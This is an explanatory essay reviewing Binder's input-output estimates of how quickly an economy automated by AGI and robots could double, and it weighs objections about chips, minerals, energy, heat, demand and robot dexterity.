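His data are input-output tables, which the US government compiles by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and the technical version of Binder's work, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of them. Other official data show how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. The calculation rests on one equation:

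x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Now x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is what industries use up as materials and services, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that all of them need to grow at the rate g. With a single good, this becomes the formula above. With hundreds, the growth rate also depends on the mix of goods, since an economy that makes mostly machine tools can grow faster than one that makes mostly restaurant meals. John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that grows fastest, and Binder calls its growth rate the von Neumann rate.

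For the United States, with free labour and normal working hours, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. The mix of output is very different from today's, with construction rising from 5% to 20% and machinery from 1% to 17%.

Binder then adds the cost of the robots and chips that replace workers. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four people, and that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130. The second figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Even if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times the computing, the economy's doubling time at normal hours rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1.

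Robots are cheap compared with everything else the economy has to build. By Binder's figures, a robot could pay for itself in six weeks, and robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the mix of production that grows fastest. Most of the rest is buildings, metals, machinery and other equipment, so making the robots free would hardly speed up growth.

The next table gives doubling times in years. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it. "Wartime hours" means staffing every plant day and night, with normal stops for maintenance.

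| Assumption | Normal hours | Wartime hours | No stops at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Time to build and install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume about half of net output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder sums this up as a doubling "roughly every year", or well under two years with construction lags. He also estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is shorter than the 2.2 years in the table, probably because it leaves out lags and more expensive mining. Cruder tables for other rich countries gave free-labour doubling times of 1.8 years for Germany and 1.4 for Japan, so the result is not peculiar to American data.

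### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the United States would take to reach that mix if AGI arrived today and nobody's standard of living fell. Machinery output doubles within months because so little of today's economy makes machinery. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each dollar it earns.

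Electricity and other utilities double in 2.4 years with wartime hours and no delays. If new equipment takes half a year to arrive and half of output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

Doubling electricity generation in four years is ambitious but not unheard of. China did it in about five years, from 2002 to 2007, with human workers. The United States has barely increased its own generation in two decades. Binder forecasts that the second doubling will take little more than two years, which no large country has achieved.

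He finds that the transition needs little investment at the start. In a simpler model, investors put 13% of national output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, total output still doubles in about twelve years, because the sector finances most of its own growth. The forecast therefore depends less on early investment than one might guess, provided that the automated sector can do without outside workers.

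### Average factories and new ones

The 2017 tables show what an average dollar of output required, but growth depends on what the next dollar requires. The next power station may have to be built on a worse site, with a longer transmission line. The official figures also count equipment at its value after wear, though a machine that has lost half its value may still produce almost as much as a new one. In an economy that doubles every year, nearly all the equipment would be new, so each dollar of output might require more capital than the tables show. If it required 50% more, the doubling time in the one-good model would rise from 17 months to 28.

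Binder thinks the averages are off in the other direction. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he notes that a factory more productive than 90% of its rivals makes about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, though he assumes AI could close only a third of that gap. Robots also don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Equipment could be cheaper and less durable, since a machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

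Binder also finds that an economy with free labour could reproduce itself more than twice as fast with the production methods of 1947 as with those of 2017, because manufacturers have since replaced workers with expensive machines. Combining these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. The individual gains are much less certain than the original calculation, and he calls this part "a grab bag", but they make it hard to argue that the averages must be too optimistic.

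Advanced chips are a more specific problem. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling their production every year might be the hardest step. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment and that manufacturers can compensate for long lead times by expanding early. He conceded that one of his larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. That is a real weakness because his tables assume that money and materials can expand chip production, but the necessary machines and mirrors each come from a single company. Robots could use older, simpler chips for some of their work, but the servers that run their AI could not easily do so.

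### Tasks that resist automation

Binder answers the weak-link models much as Erdil and Besiroglu do, by arguing that people freed from automated jobs can do the tasks that remain. If one task in twenty still needs a person, production can grow 20-fold before workers run short, and by then AI would probably have learned the last tasks too.

The arithmetic is right if everyone can switch to the remaining tasks. Suppose 5% of workers do those tasks today and only another 10% of the workforce could learn them within a few years. Production could then triple, which is fewer than two doublings. The last tasks may also be the hardest to learn, such as polishing lithography mirrors or repairing a live substation.

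Even so, a threefold increase in industrial output within a few years would be extraordinary. A shortage of people would then pause growth until enough people or machines had learned the remaining work.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Growth this fast would use up the best deposits quickly. In 1900, miners dug ore that was about 2% copper, and today they dig ore that is about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore of about 0.15%. That is close to a natural barrier at around 0.1%, below which copper atoms are locked into ordinary rock and may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract.

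Higher mining costs would not slow the economy much before that, because mining is only about 1% of output. Doubling the equipment that all mines and wells need reduces growth from 0.79 a year to 0.70, and most of the loss comes from oil and gas. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. It conducts 61% as well as copper of the same thickness, but is much lighter and far more abundant.

Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. Binder therefore also models an economy that runs on electricity from solar panels and four-hour batteries. It grows at a rate of 0.45 a year, doubling every 18 months before allowing for construction lags. Readers pointed out that four hours of storage would not keep a grid running, and he agreed.

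Solar panels are the limiting factor in such an economy. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a solar power industry today needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, so nothing that depends on it can grow faster than about 64% a year. He also designs a minimal system of thin, short-lived panels that could generate as much energy in about ten days as was used to make it. This would remove the limit, but it relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so it belongs to a later stage than the one his main calculation covers.

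### Permits, customers and heat

Binder's faster scenarios assume that regulation doesn't delay AI or robots. Robots would not by themselves shorten the waits for permits and grid connections that data centres already face. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder expects competition between countries to weaken such limits. But the first country to allow the robots might start with little industry. A country with 1% of the world's industry would need nearly seven doublings to match the world's current total, and during those years it would still depend on other countries for machine tools and chips.

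Demand might also run out. One reader of Binder's series asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary consumers could absorb more than three doublings of output. After that, someone would have to want factories for their own sake. Another reader suggested governments in an arms race, which is plausible but very different from ordinary economic growth.

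*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), an essay on the blog Technosphere, argues that AI cannot cause explosive growth because more efficient machines lead people to use more energy in total, all of which ends up as heat. This limit is real, but today's energy use is some distance below it. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Waste heat equal to 1% of that would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Reaching that level would take a 67-fold increase in today's energy use of 18 terawatts, or about six doublings. Solar panels would add less heat than reactors, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. Binder calculates that covering all land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is just over eight doublings of today's use.

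Like the limits on land and energy in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, heat would therefore come too late to prevent an industrial explosion.

Binder's main result still holds despite these objections if machines can do the work, but it doesn't establish that they will. The forum user who reposted a podcast about Binder's calculations, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the calculations show such an explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

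### Whether AI can run the robots

Binder argues that an AI able to do every job people can do remotely could also operate a robot. Remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. He says the machinery is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch, so a capable mind can evidently do a lot with a crude hand. Engineers could also redesign factories so that robots never have to hold a tool made for people.

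The argument depends on the word "every". An AI that does 95% of office work could transform the economy without being able to thread a cable through a wall. Companies may well build such an AI first. Binder himself says that current systems are not close to AGI.

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks robots' hands are the problem. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. He still held this view in February 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported it in Fortune.

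Brooks's argument is mainly about data. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, said in 2025 that they would train their robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. But a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and video captures none of their signals. AI learned to recognize speech and images from recordings that engineers already knew how to make and process. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks adds that no robot hand with jointed fingers has yet been strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most factories still use two parallel jaws or a suction cup.

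He illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment by Roland Johansson at Umeå University in Sweden. A volunteer took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she dropped matches and took about four times as long.

But she did light the match, which supports Binder as much as Brooks. In Binder's model, an economy whose robots cost ten times as much still doubles about every two years, so a robot that takes four times as long as a person could be good enough. Mistakes are more damaging than slowness. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps will complete a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time. A person with numb fingers notices a dropped match and picks up another, and factory robots would need to recover from their mistakes just as reliably.

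Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he wrote that a new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. These timescales are for human researchers. Capable AI might shorten them, but it would still have to test robot hands on real objects and wear them out to learn how long they last. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

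He also argues that a robot's price can fall only so far, because the robot has to be strong enough to lift its load. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times larger than they need to be, so their price might fall fourfold at most. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview for Newsweek, he suggested that robots that lift things might become only twice as efficient. These limits are further evidence against the same-rate form, but they are consistent with the replication form, because robots already cost little compared with the factories around them.

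### Robots so far

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took about six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. The stock reached roughly 4.7 million in 2024. Factories installed about 540,000 new robots that year, slightly fewer than in 2022, and a stock that grows by the same number each year is growing linearly rather than exponentially.

Other physical products have spread faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years while demand was strong. A one-year doubling would be only twice as fast. But those industries could draw workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy, whereas an industrial explosion would eventually have to expand the whole economy at that pace.

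Humanoid robots are still rare. Robots In Life's *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years* puts the number shipped at more than 15,000. Epoch AI has estimated that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. Output would have to double about every six months to go from 15,000 to even 5 million in four years.

Prices are less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Both prices would satisfy Binder's assumption of $30,000 if the robots could do the work.

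So far, robots do very little of the work of building robots. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Figure's robots spent much of that year at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. Both are real jobs, but they consist of a few repeated movements with objects that are easy to grip. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

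Robots have been building robots for a long time. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc opened a plant in 2001 where its robots assembled about 50 others a day and could run for weeks without supervision. People still designed the robots, maintained the plant and worked for the suppliers of castings, cables and chips. Fanuc made as many robots as its customers ordered.
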